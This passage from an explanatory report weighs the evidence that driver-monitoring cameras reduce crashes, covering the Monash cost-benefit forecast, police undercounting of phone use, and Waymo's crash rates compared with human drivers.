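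The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the research arm of the American Trucking Associations, is recruiting fleets for a larger study, asking them for safety figures from before and after they installed driver-facing cameras (Lockridge, *ATRI Wants Motor Carriers for Driver-Facing Camera Study*, June 2026). ATRI's 2023 research found that companies were reluctant to use the cameras because of drivers' privacy, confusion about who could use the video, and fear that recordings would make their drivers look more negligent.

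The main risk to ATRI's study is that companies may buy cameras after a bad year. A fleet that averages 24 crashes a year but has 30 in one year by chance will probably have about 20% fewer the next year, even if it changes nothing. ATRI could guard against this by collecting figures for the same years from similar fleets without cameras.

### Forecasts of lives and injuries saved

Without crash results, the case for mandatory monitoring depends on forecasts calculated by multiplying the number of relevant crashes by the share that monitoring is assumed to prevent. The Monash paper estimates the benefits in Victoria, Australia, of equipping cars to meet Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol.

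Fitzharris and colleagues studied 393 crashes that put a driver in one of two Melbourne trauma hospitals. Investigators had interviewed drivers, inspected cars and reconstructed each crash. After weighting the sample to match all hospitalised drivers, the researchers found that distraction or drowsiness had contributed directly to 39.3% of the crashes, and they used this share in their forecast. Including alcohol, drugs and sudden illness raised the share to 54%, but the forecast leaves these out because nobody knows how well monitoring handles them.

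They assumed 70% for the second number. Of the 4,729 such crashes in Victoria each year, 39.3% is 1,858, and 70% of those is 1,301. They assumed that these 1,301 crashes would still happen but cause only minor injuries, which would save AUD 1.51 billion a year. Fitting a DMS to every car and van in the state would cost AUD 0.53 billion, so one year's savings would be 2.82 times the cost. When they spread the installation over 30 years as new cars replace old ones, the ratio rises to 21.8.

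| Assumed effectiveness | Serious-injury crashes prevented or made less severe over 30 years | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 39,954 | 21.8 |
| 50% | 28,539 | 15.6 |
| 10% | about 5,700 | about 3.1 |

The last row scales the other results down. Monitoring would be worth its cost even if its effectiveness were very low, because a camera system costs only about AUD 100 per car and a serious injury costs society over AUD 1 million. The number of crashes prevented is much less certain, since it falls in proportion to the assumed effectiveness. Monash University's *Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries* gives the public the figure of nearly 40,000.

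The 70% estimate is probably too high. Fitzharris and colleagues based it partly on a 50% to 66% fall in distraction or fatigue events after warnings, which is not a fall in crashes. They also used the 30% to 80% reduction in particular crash types from emergency braking and lane keeping, but new cars can have those features without a DMS. Monitoring only makes them react sooner when the driver is inattentive, so the forecast should include just the added benefit of that earlier reaction. Fitzharris and colleagues acknowledge that no field trial has tested a DMS combined with these features, and they call for one urgently.

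Lenné, a co-author of the forecast, supplied the cost estimates and background material. According to the paper, Fitzharris did the economic analysis independently. Even a higher price would make little difference to the result. Seeing Machines' interest in the result matters more for the choice of evidence on effectiveness, some of which comes from trials of its own products.

The share of crashes that driver monitoring could address is also uncertain. According to IIHS, distraction and drowsiness were implicated in almost 4,000 US road deaths in 2023, about a tenth of that year's 40,901. The Monash share is four times as high. Some of the gap comes from differences in country and type of crash, and some from how thoroughly each crash was investigated, since American police rarely have time to reconstruct one. Distraction or drowsiness can also contribute to a crash that would have happened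 anyway. For example, a tired driver speeding on a wet bend might have crashed even if fully awake.

The European Commission estimated in 2022 that its package of new vehicle safety rules would save 25,000 lives by 2038. Press reports have credited the whole figure to driver cameras. The package includes drowsiness and distraction warnings, but also speed assistance, automatic emergency braking and lane keeping for cars, and blind-spot detection for lorries and buses. The drowsiness warning doesn't require a camera. Driver monitoring accounts for only part of the estimate, and the size of that part is unknown.

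### What crash records miss

Police often cannot tell that a driver was distracted. Cox, Teoh and MacInnis (2026), in *Undercounting of cellphone use in police crash reports*, linked nearly 17,000 police-reported crashes in four US states to data from safe-driving apps, which record when a phone is unlocked, handled or in a call. They treated records within 15 minutes and one mile of each other as the same crash.

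Drivers had used a phone in the 30 seconds before 8% of the two-vehicle crashes and 7% of the single-vehicle ones, but the police noted phone use in less than 1%. Cox and colleagues estimated that police reports undercount phone use by a factor of at least 7. The counts in IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) imply a factor of about 30 for the 15,301 two-vehicle crashes, in which the apps recorded 1,230 instances of phone use and the police recorded 39.

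Some of that phone use was harmless. The apps count a phone showing a map as in use, and a driver who put the phone down 25 seconds before a crash may have been watching the road by then. The apps still recorded 691 instances within 10 seconds of impact, about 18 times the police figure. On the other hand, people who volunteer for a safe-driving app are probably more careful than average, and the apps miss drivers who use their phones through the car's screen.

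Missing records do less harm to a DMS evaluation if they are missing equally for all cars. If police record one phone crash in ten whether or not the car has a camera, the ratio between the two groups stays correct, but the study has only a tenth of the cases. The comparison becomes misleading when the monitor makes distraction more likely to be recorded. Investigators know about the San Antonio driver's glances because the Ford had stored them. A study that counted distraction crashes could therefore find more of them in monitored cars only because those cars store evidence. Counting all rear-end crashes, as Cicchino did, avoids that problem.

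Reports of Level 2 crashes are uneven for a similar reason. NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies since June 2021 to report certain crashes in which automation was on shortly before impact. Tesla reportedly accounts for 2,439 of the Level 2 reports. Its cars send crash data to the company wirelessly, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an owners' forum, so a high count partly reflects how much a company knows about its crashes. Tesla also has a very large fleet whose owners use the system heavily.

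The order does not require companies to report how far people drive with the automation on, so nobody can turn the counts into rates. Sierra Espeland of NHTSA presented an analysis of the reports on more highly automated vehicles in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (2026) and stated that the figures were descriptive and supported no claims about safety.

### Waymo's crash rate without a driver

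Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate a crash rate for cars that have no driver to monitor. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. It excluded motorways, where the driverless cars did not yet run.

Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report real crashes. To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 Level 4 crashes they assessed, across all companies, met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%).

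Compared with human drivers, the result was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and about the same in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's rate of running into the vehicle ahead was 91% lower, but this is based on only two crashes. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, partly because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty.

The human crash rate that Waymo is compared with includes drivers who were drunk, asleep or reading a phone. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) mentions such lapses, which a DMS is supposed to catch, as a reason for the difference. For monitoring, a fair comparison would be between Waymo and human drivers whose cars had warned them in time, but no crash rate exists for those drivers. Waymo's result also cannot be applied to Level 2, where the car depends on a human supervisor and, as IIHS points out,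 monotony and misplaced trust add risks.
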